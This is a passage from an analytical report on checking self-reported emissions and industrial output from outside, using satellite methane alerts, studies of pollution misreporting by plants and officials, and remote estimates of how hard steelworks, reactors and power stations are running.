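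The reduction in emissions is easier to judge for a leak in Algeria, because it had lasted for decades and would probably have continued. The government and the operator dealt with it in 2024 after a MARS alert. UNEP equates the yearly reduction with the emissions of half a million cars. At 20 cars per tonne of methane, that is about 25,000 tonnes a year, or nearly 3 tonnes an hour. In Nigeria, a large leak had lasted six months before an alert led the operator to replace the faulty equipment, which took less than two weeks.

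### Argentina and the United States

In 2025 the United States received alerts about 350 sources, more than any other country, and answered 2% of them, or about seven. Baker reports that this was the lowest response rate, compared with 21% for Turkmenistan and 100% for Argentina, Mexico and Brazil.

Argentina's constitution gives its provinces ownership of natural resources, and four oil and gas provinces have their own officials as MARS contacts. These officials therefore have an interest in the gas and some power over the companies that produce it. In Neuquén province, an inspection after an alert found that an operator had vented gas unburned, contrary to what it had first reported. The authorities pressed the company to reply to UNEP, and it promised better maintenance. Satellite images have since shown the flare burning and no further plumes.

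Other replies from Argentina were more routine. At a field in Santa Cruz, carbon dioxide in the gas kept putting out the burners in flare pits, and the operator changed the burner design.

The American response rate is low even though the federal government, New Mexico and Colorado had each named a contact by September 2025. Texas had not. The number of alerts may be part of the problem, because an official can investigate a handful of leaks more easily than 350. American officials also deal with many private operators, and a MARS notice does not oblige any of them to reply.

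State ownership doesn't guarantee a response to alerts, as Turkmenistan's 21% response rate shows. Operators with little money can still respond. Yemen's contact works at a national oil company that has investigated every alert despite having no methane detectors. The company has replaced more than 50 leaking valves at one site and temporarily shut down fields when repairs failed.

### Why so few alerts get an answer

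The reasons for the missing replies are partly guesswork, because UNEP learns most from those who do reply. The most important is probably the lack of a legal duty to respond. UNEP cannot fine anyone or send inspectors to a gas field. China could act against CFC-11 makers because production was already illegal, but many methane releases break no rule, so even a willing official may be unable to demand anything from the operator.

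Some governments have nobody assigned to receive the alerts. UNEP had sent notices to 34 countries by early 2026, while 25 countries had named a contact by September 2025. Russia and Iran, where satellites have found some of the largest releases, were not among the 25.

A leak may also be over before the notice arrives. On 6 June 2025, strong winds blew out a flare in Libya's Zaggut basin, and methane escaped for about four hours until the operator could safely relight it. A notice can arrive up to 15 days after the observation, so an operator in that position may find everything working and see no reason to reply. This operator did explain what had happened.

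Operators sometimes have grounds to dispute the source of a plume, as they do with Carbon Mapper's. Grouping plumes by source should help, because five plumes from the same tank are harder to dismiss than one. It is unclear how many alerts go unanswered because of such disputes.

Cost is a better explanation for unrepaired leaks than for missing replies. The owners of an offshore platform in the Gulf of Thailand expected that fixing a poorly working flare would take until 2026. Pemex, Mexico's state oil company, was still studying what new equipment it would need to stop another offshore source. In both cases, UNEP received feedback long before any repair. Cost may still explain some missing replies, because a company that can't afford a repair may prefer not to confirm the leak in writing.

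Many repairs are cheap, and leaks can sometimes be found without special equipment. Staff at one company in Kazakhstan looked, listened and smelled for the leak, tested with soap foam, and replaced a valve.

### The IEA's guide for governments

The International Energy Agency wrote a procedure with UNEP for governments that want to answer more alerts. The IEA's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* sorts alerts into three levels of urgency by emission rate and by whether the source has leaked before. It suggests these time limits, in days:

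| Step | Urgent | Fast | Regular |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official takes on the alert and classifies it | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The official notifies the likely operator | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The operator finds the source and repairs it or plans a repair | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| The official verifies the operator's answer | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| The official records the case and reports to UNEP | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| **Total** | **30** | **60** | **90** |

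Even the urgent schedule allows a lot of methane to escape. A leak of 3 tonnes an hour would release about 1,900 tonnes in the 27 days between the satellite image and the repair, if the notice took 15 days and the operator finished on the last permitted day. UNEP could send notices sooner, but that won't help much where nobody acts on them.

The time limits are not binding, and the IEA acknowledges that they are ambitious. It advises governments to give officials clear legal authority to demand a reply, information and repairs from an operator, and enough staff and money to follow up. This advice probably matters more than the exact number of days, because an official without that authority can complete the first two steps on time and then wait indefinitely for the third.

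### The US Super Emitter Program

The United States created EPA's Super Emitter Program in its 2024 oil and gas rules. The program lets certified outside groups use remote sensing to report methane releases of at least 100 kilograms an hour. Unlike a MARS notice, such a report legally requires the operator to investigate, whether or not the company has joined OGMP 2.0.

The program has had little chance to show whether a duty works. The Trump administration, in office since January 2025, delayed it until 2027, according to Offshore Engineer's *US Set to Roll Back Methane Leak Controls on Oil and Gas* (2026). On 7 October 2026, EPA (2026) announced that it would propose to rescind the program, citing "serious legal concerns" and arguing that the program was unnecessary under the Clean Air Act and not effective. The announcement gives no count of reports, investigations or repairs, so the claim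 that the program was not effective is hard to assess. Even a low count would not prove the claim, because the program was delayed.

EPA's estimate of $45 billion in savings covers the whole proposal, which also loosens rules on low-producing wells, associated gas and pollution-control equipment, so it doesn't show the cost of answering outsiders' reports. An operator who receives a report has to pay for an investigation even if the report is a false alarm, so the burden depends partly on how strictly EPA certifies the groups that send reports. The blind tests suggest that EPA could keep false alarms low by accepting only the better combinations of satellite and analyst.

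On 7 October, EPA said the proposal was days away. On 28 October, Simon and Siegler (2026) still described the rollback as something the administration wanted to do, in *Trump administration wants to remove regulations on a super planet-heating gas*. A proposal alone would not end the program, because EPA has to consider public comments before it can issue a final rule.

### The plan for an 80% response rate

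On 23 June 2026, UNEP and Bloomberg Philanthropies, Michael Bloomberg's charity, announced a plan to help countries raise their response rate to 80% by 2030. Only ten countries had reached that level. UNEP intends to train officials to interpret alerts, work more closely with national oil companies through OGMP 2.0, and make its public data easier to use, but none of these measures creates a legal duty to reply.

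The target is for countries to reply to alerts, not to repair the leaks. *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (Global Issues, 2026), a republished UN News article, describes the aim as helping countries "investigate and fix" 80% of major leaks. UNEP's own announcement is more modest, saying that countries should investigate the causes and put the emissions "on a path to mitigation". A country could therefore reach 80% while many of its leaks continued, provided it explained them.

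If the 80% target is a world average, it will be very hard to reach without the United States. At least 350 of the roughly 1,500 sources that UNEP had sent alerts about by early 2026 appear to have been American. If that mix stayed the same and the United States answered 2% of its alerts, the world response rate would be only about 77%, even if every other country answered every alert.

UNEP is also adding sources that will be harder to deal with. In May 2026 it announced that MARS would send alerts to the coal and waste sectors, where some landfills and mine shafts release methane continuously by design. It also plans to use more data from sensitive satellites such as Carbon Mapper's. Both changes will produce more alerts, so the response rate could fall even if the number of replies grows. Of the 50 largest methane sources in UNEP's 2026 analysis, 19 were coal sites in China, which had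 not named a MARS contact by September 2025.

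## When outside observation exposes a false report

Governments and companies leave most of UNEP's methane alerts unanswered, whereas China announced a crackdown within months of the first CFC-11 paper. The cases so far, together with some from air pollution, farming and forestry, suggest that outsiders can expose a false report and get it corrected when:

- the activity releases something that nobody can easily contain
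- the release lasts long enough to measure and stands out from other sources
- observers know how much of it to expect, ideally none
- they can trace it to a place
- somebody can go there and look
- somebody with power over the site has a reason to act

### A release that outsiders can measure

Containment matters because an instrument in the open air detects only what escapes. Foam makers could not contain all of their CFC-11, and the gas that escaped exposed the illegal production.

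Observers can also miss a release that starts and ends between measurements. Farmers in the Indian states of Punjab and Haryana burn crop stubble after the harvest, and officials have counted the fires with satellites that pass at fixed times of day. According to The Week's *Satellites missing most farm fires in Punjab Haryana* (2025), the research group iFOREST found that more than 90% of Punjab's large fires in 2024 and 2025 burned after 3 pm, compared with 3% in 2021. NASA's *New Timing for Stubble Burning in India* (2025) reports that most fires now burn between 4 and 6 pm, so monitoring that relies only on the usual satellites misses many of them. Farmers may be burning later to avoid the satellites or for other reasons.

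Burnt ground stays visible much longer than the fire. Sentinel-2 maps of burnt land show that stubble burning in Punjab has declined, which the fire counts could no longer establish.

CFC-11 was easy to judge because reported production was close to zero. Carbon dioxide is much harder because oceans and forests absorb and release huge amounts of it. Bennedsen (2019), in *Designing a statistical procedure for monitoring global carbon dioxide emissions*, points out that third parties can't directly measure a country's total, and proposes a test that accumulates evidence year by year. Suppose random errors throw the world's carbon accounts off by 2 billion tonnes in a typical year, in either direction, and countries together under-report by 2 billion tonnes every year. One year's imbalance would be weak evidence of under-reporting, but over nine years the random errors average out to about 0.7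 billion tonnes, so a steady shortfall of 2 billion stands out. In Bennedsen's simulations, the test could detect under-reporting fast enough to inform the Paris Agreement's five-yearly review. But because it tests the world total, it could not identify the country responsible.

### Location, inspection and a reason to act

Satellites may locate a leak precisely without showing why the operator did not record it. In October 2022, satellites observed seven methane clouds over 20 days near a flare pit at Kuwait's Burgan oilfield, and the operator said its own monitors had never registered the leaks (Insurance Journal, 2023, lists several such cases). The monitors may have been broken or badly placed, or somebody may have ignored them. Only someone with access to the site and its records could find out.

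Brazil's experience is good evidence that observation works when somebody acts on it. A satellite system called DETER sends environmental authorities near-real-time alerts about forest clearing in the Amazon. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) uses cloud cover as a natural experiment. Clouds hide clearings from the satellite and so leave inspectors with less information, for reasons unrelated to how much people want to clear. The paper finds that monitoring and enforcement together effectively curbed deforestation. A working-paper version, *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon*, adds that the result did not come from illegal clearing moving to neighbouring areas.

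Methane in the United States is an example of satellite monitoring without the enforcement. In August 2020, the first Trump administration removed a federal requirement that oil and gas companies find and repair leaks, while the satellite instrument TROPOMI continued to measure methane over the same wells. Du, Ru and Almond (2024), in *Rapid Increases in Methane Concentrations*, found that concentrations near oil and gas sites promptly rose by 5 parts per billion relative to areas without them. Oil production was also recovering from the pandemic slump, and the comparison may not fully remove that effect, but satellite monitoring didn't prevent the increase.

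Some officials are not ready to use satellite data, even if they want to. Parson, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Control of Methane Emissions Using Satellite Data*, write that most regulators working on methane do not yet fully understand what the satellites provide or how to use it.

### Chinese power plants and their sulfur monitors

Some false reports come from instruments rather than calculations. China requires its large polluters to install monitors in their chimneys, and by the end of 2013 more than 14,000 firms had to publish hourly readings. On 1 July 2014, the sulfur dioxide limit for existing coal power plants fell from 400 milligrams per cubic metre of flue gas to 200 in most places, and to 50 in "key regions", the crowded and polluted areas mainly around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta.

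Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared the plants' readings with data from a NASA satellite. They had monitor data from 256 plants in four provinces between November 2013 and July 2016. For each plant, they averaged the satellite's sulfur dioxide readings within 35 kilometres. That average includes emissions from every source in the circle, so they kept only the 35 plants that had at least half of the power capacity there. They then estimated how much each measure dropped at the deadline for the tighter standards, after allowing for the season, differences between years and, for the satellite, the weather.

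| | Other regions | Key regions |
|---|---|---|
| New limit (mg per cubic metre) | 200 | 50 |
| Fall in the plants' own readings | 28% | 40% |
| Fall in the satellite measure | 19% | about zero |

(The paper gives the three falls as 32.5%, 51% and 20.8%. Those are log points, which exaggerate large falls when read as percentages.)

Satellite data largely confirmed the reported cuts outside the key regions. The satellite readings there fell less than reported emissions, which is unsurprising because other sources in the circle faced no new limit. When the researchers kept only plants with at least 70% of local capacity, the two declines were almost identical.

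The monitor and satellite readings diverged where the limit was hardest to meet. If plants in key regions had cut sulfur dioxide as much as their monitors indicated, the satellite should have detected a fall of roughly 28%, based on its performance elsewhere. It detected none. However, the result rests on 190 monthly observations, probably from only about seven plants. Judging by the published standard errors, a discrepancy this large could occur by chance perhaps one time in ten.

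Other evidence makes manipulation a more likely explanation. Plants in key regions sometimes stopped supplying data for a few weeks, saying that their pollution controls had failed, and reported much better compliance when they resumed. Plants elsewhere showed no such jump. The penalty for falsifying data had historically been lower than the penalty for exceeding the limit, so a manager who couldn't comply had a reason to cheat.

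There are also innocent explanations. A plant could have shifted production to dirtier boilers that had no monitor, and every published reading might still be accurate. Nearby factories could have emitted more and masked a real cut by the plants, but the team checked the factories' monitors and found no such increase. About half of the hourly readings reported in key regions exceeded the new limit, so cheating was far from universal. Karplus and colleagues call manipulation "plausible", which seems about right.

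### Air monitors that ran every sixth day

An official record can mislead even if every reading in it is correct. EPA uses ground monitors to decide whether US counties meet national limits on particle pollution. A county that fails faces tougher permits for its factories and can lose federal highway money. Many monitors use filters that staff have to collect and analyse, so EPA lets some monitors run only one day in six to save money. It publishes the schedule of sampling days a year ahead.

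Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to check air pollution on the five days out of six when monitors were off. NASA's Terra satellite passes over at about 10:30 every morning and measures how much the particles in the air dim the sunlight. Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013. Ordinary causes can't easily explain a difference between them, because weather doesn't follow a six-day cycle, and weekend traffic cancels out as the monitoring day falls once on each day of the week over six weeks.

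The air contained 1.6% more particle pollution on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. Pollution was similar across the five unmonitored days and dropped only on the day the monitor ran. If pollution at ground level followed the satellite measure, the official average would be about 1.3% too low. That error is small, but the gap between monitored and unmonitored days exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual standard. Zou found no gap when pollution had been well below the standard. Local people seem to have cut pollution on monitoring days mainly when the county risked violating the standard.

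Two further checks support this reading. Sites with daily monitoring had no gap. Zou also followed 490 places where EPA's monitor was retired. The national monitoring calendar continued, so Zou could still compare the days when the monitor would have run with other days. The gap had been about 2.1% while the monitors operated, and it closed after they were retired because pollution rose on the former monitoring days.

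Local governments may have helped produce the gap. Many cities issue bad-air warnings that urge residents to drive less and save energy, and they were 10% more likely to begin one on a monitoring day, which amounts to about 100 of the 6,232 warnings. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-products factories, which usually have spare capacity and can more easily choose when to run.

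### Wrong methods and concealment

In both studies, the evidence that the official data were misleading is stronger than the evidence about who was responsible. Karplus and colleagues averaged over several plants, so they can't tell which of them cheated, if any did. Zou can't tell how much of the gap came from factories, officials, or drivers who heeded a warning. A prosecutor would need to know who was responsible, but a scientist could correct a national pollution map without knowing.

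Errors from a poor method, such as an outdated emission factor, tend not to change with what the operator stands to gain from misreporting. If the error grows when accurate reporting would hurt the operator more, as it did in China's key regions, deliberate concealment is more likely.

Until 2012, local officials in China collected readings from city air monitors and passed them to the central government, which judged those officials partly on air quality. The stations then began sending their data directly to the central government in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) examined 654 stations in 123 cities and found that reported PM10, a measure of small airborne particles, jumped by 35% at the switch and stayed higher. Satellite measurements showed no jump. The PM10 instruments and method had not changed, so a faulty method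 can't explain the increase in reported PM10.

Part of the jump may still have come from a simultaneous rule change, which raised the minimum for a daily average from 12 hours of data to 20. Under the old rule, hours could be missing because an official had left out the dirtiest ones to manipulate the average, or because a monitor had broken. The average jump across cities also doesn't show that every city under-reported. Of 74 cities with their own estimates, 33 showed statistically clear under-reporting.

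E&E News' *US companies routinely underestimate their emissions* describes an analysis of S&P 500 companies' voluntary carbon reports. The companies later revised 58% of their estimates, usually upward. A company that publicly corrects itself is probably not hiding much. But random mistakes would have led to downward revisions about as often as upward ones, so the companies were either leaving out sources or choosing flattering methods.

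In *Do Firms Manipulate Their Carbon Emissions Reporting?*, Gipper, Sampson and Shi (2026) tested whether reporting responds to incentives by comparing 896 public companies' reported emissions with a model's prediction from what each company produced. In the four years after a prominent climate controversy, companies reported less than the model predicted. Other kinds of scandal had no such effect, and the shortfall was concentrated among companies that had not sold polluting assets or invested in cleaner technology. However, nobody measured the emissions, so a company that made real cuts the model didn't capture would appear to be under-reporting.

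Single events can be harder to classify as error or deception. The energy company Tallgrass reported venting about 2.1 tonnes of methane in Wyoming, at a time and place that matched a plume nearly 5 miles long seen by satellites. According to Insurance Journal, UN scientists thought it "highly unlikely" that so little gas could explain the plume. A miscalculation seems more likely than concealment, because a company that wanted to hide the release would be unlikely to report it, but Tallgrass could also have understated the amount on purpose.

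Outside measurements also confirm some reports that people might otherwise distrust. De Foy, Lu and Streets (2016), in *Satellite NO2 retrievals suggest China has exceeded its NOx reduction goals*, studied 18 pollution hotspots and found that the satellite trend agreed well with China's official nitrogen oxide inventories up to 2014. Evidence that some Chinese power plants misreported sulfur dioxide is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the country's other figures.

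### Whether observation improves reports

The best evidence of deterrence comes from an experiment with inspectors rather than satellites. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants had to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. An audit often cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include, so some auditors were presumably making up numbers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers and the state regulator changed this system for a random half of 473 plants. The regulator assigned each of these plants an auditor, paid from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat about 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

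Under the old system, auditors falsely reported readings as within the limit in 29% of audits. Under the new one, such false reports were 80% less common. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest sites. They had good reason to worry about an honest audit, because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. The experiment introduced all the changes together, so it can't show how much the surprise visits would have achieved without the new pay arrangements.

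More frequent measurement probably helps too. At US sites that sampled every third day instead of every sixth, Zou found a statistically insignificant gap of less than 0.3%, though some of those sites still showed signs of gaming. Operators can also avoid measurement altogether by switching off the monitor. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 US monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that appeared to shut down strategically.

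Outside monitors can lose their independence. In 2016, China's central government transferred the operation of city air monitors from local officials to six private firms. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that cities then became 16.6 percentage points more likely, from a base of 12.5%, to award other contracts to the firm running their monitors. After such a contract, reported pollution fell while the satellite measure stayed the same, and officials took fewer enforcement actions against polluters near the stations. By a rough estimate, these contracts undid 65–130% of any improvement the reform had brought in those cities.

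NASA satellites were already collecting data over these cities, the Chinese power plants and the American counties, but that evidently did not deter everyone from misreporting. People may not have known that anyone could compare their reports with the satellite data, or may have doubted that anyone would act on the results. By contrast, the plants in Gujarat knew that an accurate audit would go to a regulator with the power to punish them.

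Research by Gipper and colleagues suggests that publicity without measurement may make companies' emissions reports worse. After a climate controversy, the companies they studied also became more likely to pay an outside firm to verify their emissions, but this did not reduce under-reporting unless the board oversaw the work. The Foster School of Business's *After Climate Scandals, Some Companies Don't Fix Emissions—They Fix the Numbers* notes that the managers who hire the verifier often have a reason to manipulate the figures.

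## Telling how hard an industrial plant is running from outside

An outsider can sometimes check a factory's emissions report without measuring any gas, by estimating how much the factory produced. A satellite photograph shows that a power station exists and roughly how big it is. But a station that ran all year and one that ran for a month can look identical on the right day. The missing number is the load factor, the share of a facility's capacity that is in use over a period. Climate TRACE, the coalition that publishes estimates for individual sites, uses it to estimate a site's output, as Lancellotti, Malof and colleagues (2025), in *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE*, explain:

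output = capacity × load factor

Multiplying the output by an emission factor then gives the emissions, as in a bottom-up inventory.

A 1,000-megawatt coal plant running at full load all year would generate 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). At a load factor of 50%, it generates 4.38 TWh, and if each TWh releases 0.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, it emits about 3.9 million tonnes. Capacity changes slowly and is often public, so the load factor is usually the hard part to estimate.

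### From snapshots to a load factor

Suppose a plant is always either fully on or off, and satellites photograph it at random times. If it is running in a share p of n images, p is the best estimate of its load factor, with a typical error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a plant that is on in 60% of the images:

| Images | Images showing it on | Typical error | 95% range for the load factor |
|---|---|---|---|
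| 10 | 6 | 15 points | 30–90% |
| 40 | 24 | 8 points | 45–75% |
| 160 | 96 | 4 points | 52–68% |

Halving the error takes four times as many images, but the formula overstates the error for a plant that rarely stops. If a blast furnace stops once and restarts once in a year, and a satellite gets a clear image every ten days, an analyst can date each event to within five days. With 36 images, the estimate is then wrong by at most ten days in 365, or about 3 percentage points.

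As with midday methane surveys, more images don't help if they all come at the same hour. A plant that runs at full power from 8 am to 8 pm is on in every 11 am image, so its load factor appears to be 100% when it is 50%. Images that show only whether a plant is on or off also can't measure partial load. If the plant in the table runs at 70% power whenever it is on, its load factor is 42%, not 60%.

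### Heat from steelworks

Everything warm gives off infrared light, and hotter surfaces give off more of it, with a peak at shorter wavelengths. The peak wavelength, in micrometres, is about 2,898 divided by the temperature in kelvin, so it is about 2 micrometres for a surface at 1,200°C and about 10 for one at 20°C. The hotter surface also radiates about 640 times as much heat per square metre, because the total rises with the fourth power of the temperature in kelvin.

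The blast furnaces, coke ovens and sinter plants in a steelworks run hotter than 1,200°C, so they are easy to pick out in Sentinel-2's shortwave infrared images, which have 20-metre pixels. TransitionZero, a member of Climate TRACE, outlines each unit by hand and tracks the hotspots inside it (*Satellites and steel decarbonisation*, 2024).

The best published test provides weaker evidence than its high R² values suggest. Faruolo, Hani and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Multi-Satellite Products for Monitoring the Steel Industry*, counted hot pixels at two Spanish steelworks in 1,246 images from 2016 to 2024 and compared the yearly counts with production. R² was often above 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit. But they forced the fitted line through zero, which usually inflates R² when production never comes near zero. They also had no production figures for the two sites, so they used national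 ones. In 2024 about 69% of Spain's steel came from electric arc furnaces, which were at twelve other plants. The comparison with national pig iron production is fairer because the two steelworks have Spain's only blast furnaces.

When Faruolo and colleagues applied the method to France and Germany, their estimates of 2024 production were within 15% of the official figures. That accuracy is useful where a country publishes no figures, but it is too coarse to follow normal changes, such as the change of about 4% in Spain's output between 2023 and 2024.

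Stops and restarts are much easier to detect than the number of tonnes produced. Infrared images in Climate TRACE's *Views from above* (2023) clearly show that three of the four blast furnaces at Gary Works in Indiana had ramped down by the start of May 2020. If the four furnaces were equal and the three stopped completely, output for that quarter should have fallen by about half. Climate TRACE estimated a fall of about 25%. The furnaces may differ in size, or some may have kept running slowly, but the images alone don't show which explanation is right.

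At Dunkirk in northern France, thermal images from the British company SatVu showed when individual furnaces shut down and restarted. Its partner Floodlight, which analyses emissions, says one furnace shut down permanently on 30 March 2023 and another stayed off until October. Both accounts come from companies selling the service.

Clouds and steam can hide a furnace, and a very hot one can overload the sensor, which led Faruolo and colleagues to discard about 5% of pixels when calculating one of their two heat measures. In Climate TRACE's *POSCO Gwangyang* (2024), the estimated output of a South Korean steelworks fell by 47% between the first and second quarters of 2023. A site with five blast furnaces would rarely lose half its output in one quarter, so weather may explain the drop. Korean winters are clear and summers cloudy, and the estimates for the site typically peak around the turn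 of the year. The article gives no company figures to check the estimates against.

VIIRS, an instrument on American weather satellites, has pixels about 750 metres wide, but it can detect even a small flame at night, when reflected sunlight doesn't hide it. Elvidge (2025) describes how to calculate the hot source's temperature from the mix of wavelengths and its area from the brightness, then use both to calculate its radiant heat. For example, five square metres of flame at 1,800 kelvin radiate about 3 megawatts.

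These night readings work well for following one place over time, which doesn't require converting heat into tonnes of steel. *Conflict monitoring with VIIRS Nightfire* averaged them over 30 days for Ukraine's heavy industry. After Russia's 2022 invasion, heat from industry in unoccupied Ukraine fell sharply, and sites the two armies fought over stopped emitting entirely. Industry in areas occupied before 2022 continued as usual.

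### The reactor at Yongbyon

North Korea makes plutonium for weapons in a small reactor at Yongbyon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had no inspectors in the country since 2009, so outsiders rely heavily on satellites. The reactor's walls are far cooler than a blast furnace, and satellites such as Landsat measure heat at such low temperatures with pixels about 100 metres wide. A roof 20 metres square that is 20°C warmer than its surroundings raises a pixel's average temperature by only 0.8°C. Data centers also give off most of their heat at low temperatures.

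The cooling water is a better sign. The reactor discharges it into the Kuryong River, and the discharge is often visible in ordinary photographs. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used thermal images from September to November 2021 to confirm that the water was warm, and called this conclusive evidence that the reactor was running. In early 2022 the discharge kept a semicircle of the otherwise frozen river free of ice, according to CSIS's *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Continued Activity at Yongbyon*.

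Repeated images give a rough operating history. 38 North, a project that studies North Korea, reported in *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) that full discharge had resumed after about three months. This roughly matches the IAEA's account, cited in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025), of a shutdown for refuelling in August 2024 and a restart in mid-October. An analyst quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Satellite imagery reveals increased activity at North Korean nuclear complex* (2026) found consistent discharge from January to April 2026.

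How much plutonium the reactor makes depends on its power as well as its running time, and the power is much harder to estimate. In 2017, 38 North judged that the reactor was very likely running but that its power level was impossible to estimate, according to Africanews (2017). The physics explains why:

heat released = water flow × heat capacity × temperature rise

Warming 1,000 kilograms of water a second by 4.8°C takes 20 megawatts, and warming 500 kilograms a second by the same amount takes 10. A satellite can measure the temperature at the surface of the river but not the flow through the pipe, so the same image is consistent with either heat output.

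The reactor building is a less reliable sign of operation than the water. CSIS reviewed 29 Landsat images of the site and warned against judging from thermal images alone. A CSIS analysis found that a neighbouring foundry was the warmest spot on a July day in 2023 when the reactor was known to be running.

Since a renovation in summer 2025, the Yongbyon reactor building has shown no outward heat, although cooling water still flows. Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon* suggests that North Korea insulated the walls and roof, perhaps to hide the building's heat from infrared satellites. In an April image taken before the work, the reactor area measured 22–23°C against an average of 19°C, according to Daily NK's *North Korea installs thermal cladding at Yongbyon reactor*. Insulation can also have ordinary purposes. Whatever the reason for it, the reactor must still shed its heat, which leaves in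 the river.

### Vapor plumes from power stations

Many coal plants release white plumes of condensed water vapor from large curved cooling towers and from wet scrubbers, which wash sulfur out of the exhaust. In *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes*, Couture, Alvara and colleagues (2024) used these plumes to build Climate TRACE's method for power stations.

The team started with plants in the United States, Europe and Australia that publish their output at least hourly. For each satellite image, they looked up how much power the plant was generating when it was taken. They then trained machine-learning models to estimate from the image whether the plant was on and at what load. A second model combined the estimates from many images into an average for the previous 30 days. To test the models, the team held back some plants from training and collected data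 from plants outside these regions.

| What the models estimated | Typical error (percentage points of load) | Error from always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
| One image, cooling towers | 20–22 | 34 |
| One image, scrubbers | 26–30 | 34 |
| 30-day average, most tests | 15–20 | about 27 |
| Full year, US and European plants not used in training | 14 | – |
| Full year, Türkiye | 24 | – |

(The single-image errors are for Sentinel-2 and Planet Labs' PlanetScope satellites. Landsat images mostly gave larger ones.)

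For a plant that actually ran at 50%, an error of 14 points is more than a quarter of its output. The method still separates busy plants from nearly idle ones, and it did about as well on 50 Indian plants as on the American ones used in training. In Australia it underestimated load by 12 points on average, and its emissions estimates were no better than those from national averages. Australian plants tend to run harder than most in the training data, and the models' estimates tend toward the middle of the range. This is a serious weakness for checking self-reports, because the models will probably underestimate the output of a plant secretly running at full capacity.

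The scrubber results from Türkiye were worse still. In the published version, Couture and colleagues' single-image estimates for scrubber plants outside the training data were 30 to 41 points too low on average, though only three plants had data. The models assume that a plant always runs its scrubber. An operator who turns it off to save money emits more sulfur dioxide but may appear to generate less power.

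Weather and timing also affect the estimates. Vapor barely condenses in hot or dry air, so the team discarded scrubber images taken at 32°C or above, and at lower temperatures if the air was dry enough. The satellites pass at around 11 am, and the models learned how late-morning output relates to the monthly average mainly from plants in Europe and the United States. Estimates could easily be too low for a country whose coal plants run mostly in the evening.

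### Gas plumes downwind

Measuring carbon dioxide downwind of a power station can show how hard it is running even when there is no visible cloud. If a plant emits 60,000 tonnes a day at full load and a satellite pass implies 30,000, it was running at about half load. But the natural background level of carbon dioxide varies so much that only very large plants stand out.

The Aerospace Information Research Institute in China used data from NASA's OCO-3 to estimate emissions from 14 large coal plants. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025), the institute's parent body, the estimates ranged from about 22,000 to 82,000 tonnes a day, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.86. Better handling of wind direction was one of the main reasons the results improved on earlier work. The researchers checked the estimates against emission inventories, which is a weaker test than comparing them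 with hourly output.

There are also too few measurements to calculate a yearly load factor. Couture and colleagues cite an earlier study that obtained only 20 estimates for 14 plants between 2014 and 2018, because the satellite sees a narrow strip and clouds often block its view.

Nitrogen dioxide is easier to detect because it breaks down within hours, so it doesn't build up into a large background. TROPOMI measures it daily. However, the amount a plant releases per unit of electricity depends on its burners and pollution controls, so a plant that installs better controls can look as if it has cut production.

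### Stockpiles, tanks and flares

A shrinking coal pile shows that a plant is burning coal, but to calculate how much, an analyst also needs to know how much was delivered. If the pile shrinks by 50,000 tonnes in a month while trains bring 200,000, the plant has burned 250,000 tonnes, five times what the change in the pile alone would suggest.

Similarly, shadows on floating-roof oil tanks show how much oil a refinery is storing, but not how much it is processing. The roof rests on the oil, so the wall casts a longer shadow on it as the tank empties. With the sun 45° above the horizon, an 8-metre shadow means the roof is 8 metres below the rim, so a 20-metre tank is 60% full. A refinery can process oil all month with its tanks at a constant level, as long as deliveries replace what it uses.

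Flares are a poor guide to a refinery's output. Night images can show how much heat a flare gives off, but refineries often flare most when equipment fails or restarts, so a large flare may mean the refinery is producing less than usual.

Vehicles mostly show that people are present. Daily NK's *Satellite imagery shows Yongbyon nuclear complex in active modernization phase* lists vehicle movements and construction equipment alongside the cooling water, but the vehicles could belong to builders. Similarly, CSIS concluded from the 2022 thermal images that several other buildings at Yongbyon were occupied but not necessarily operating.

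### Plants without a usable signal

According to Lancellotti and colleagues, Climate TRACE can use vapor plumes at only 4% of the world's power plants, but those plants emit about 43% of the carbon dioxide from fuel-burning power stations, excluding biomass. For the other plants, it multiplies each plant's capacity by the average load factor for its fuel and country.

*Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions* (Gurney, Aslam and colleagues, 2024) compared both approaches with a US dataset built mainly from chimney monitors and fuel records. For 2019, 43% of the 65 plume-based estimates were within 20% of that dataset's values, compared with 9% of the 1,726 estimates based on national averages. The 43% may overstate the accuracy of the plume-based approach, because many of the 65 plants had probably been used to train the models. Gurney owns shares in a company that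 distributes the comparison data, but most of those data come from federal records that anyone can check.

Gas plants were a particular problem. Almost a third of them ran at about 2% of capacity, as is typical of plants that start up only for peak demand. Climate TRACE assumed 33%, which made its estimates for these plants about 16 times too high. Yet its estimate of total emissions for the 1,726 plants was only 14% below the comparison figure, because many errors cancelled out.

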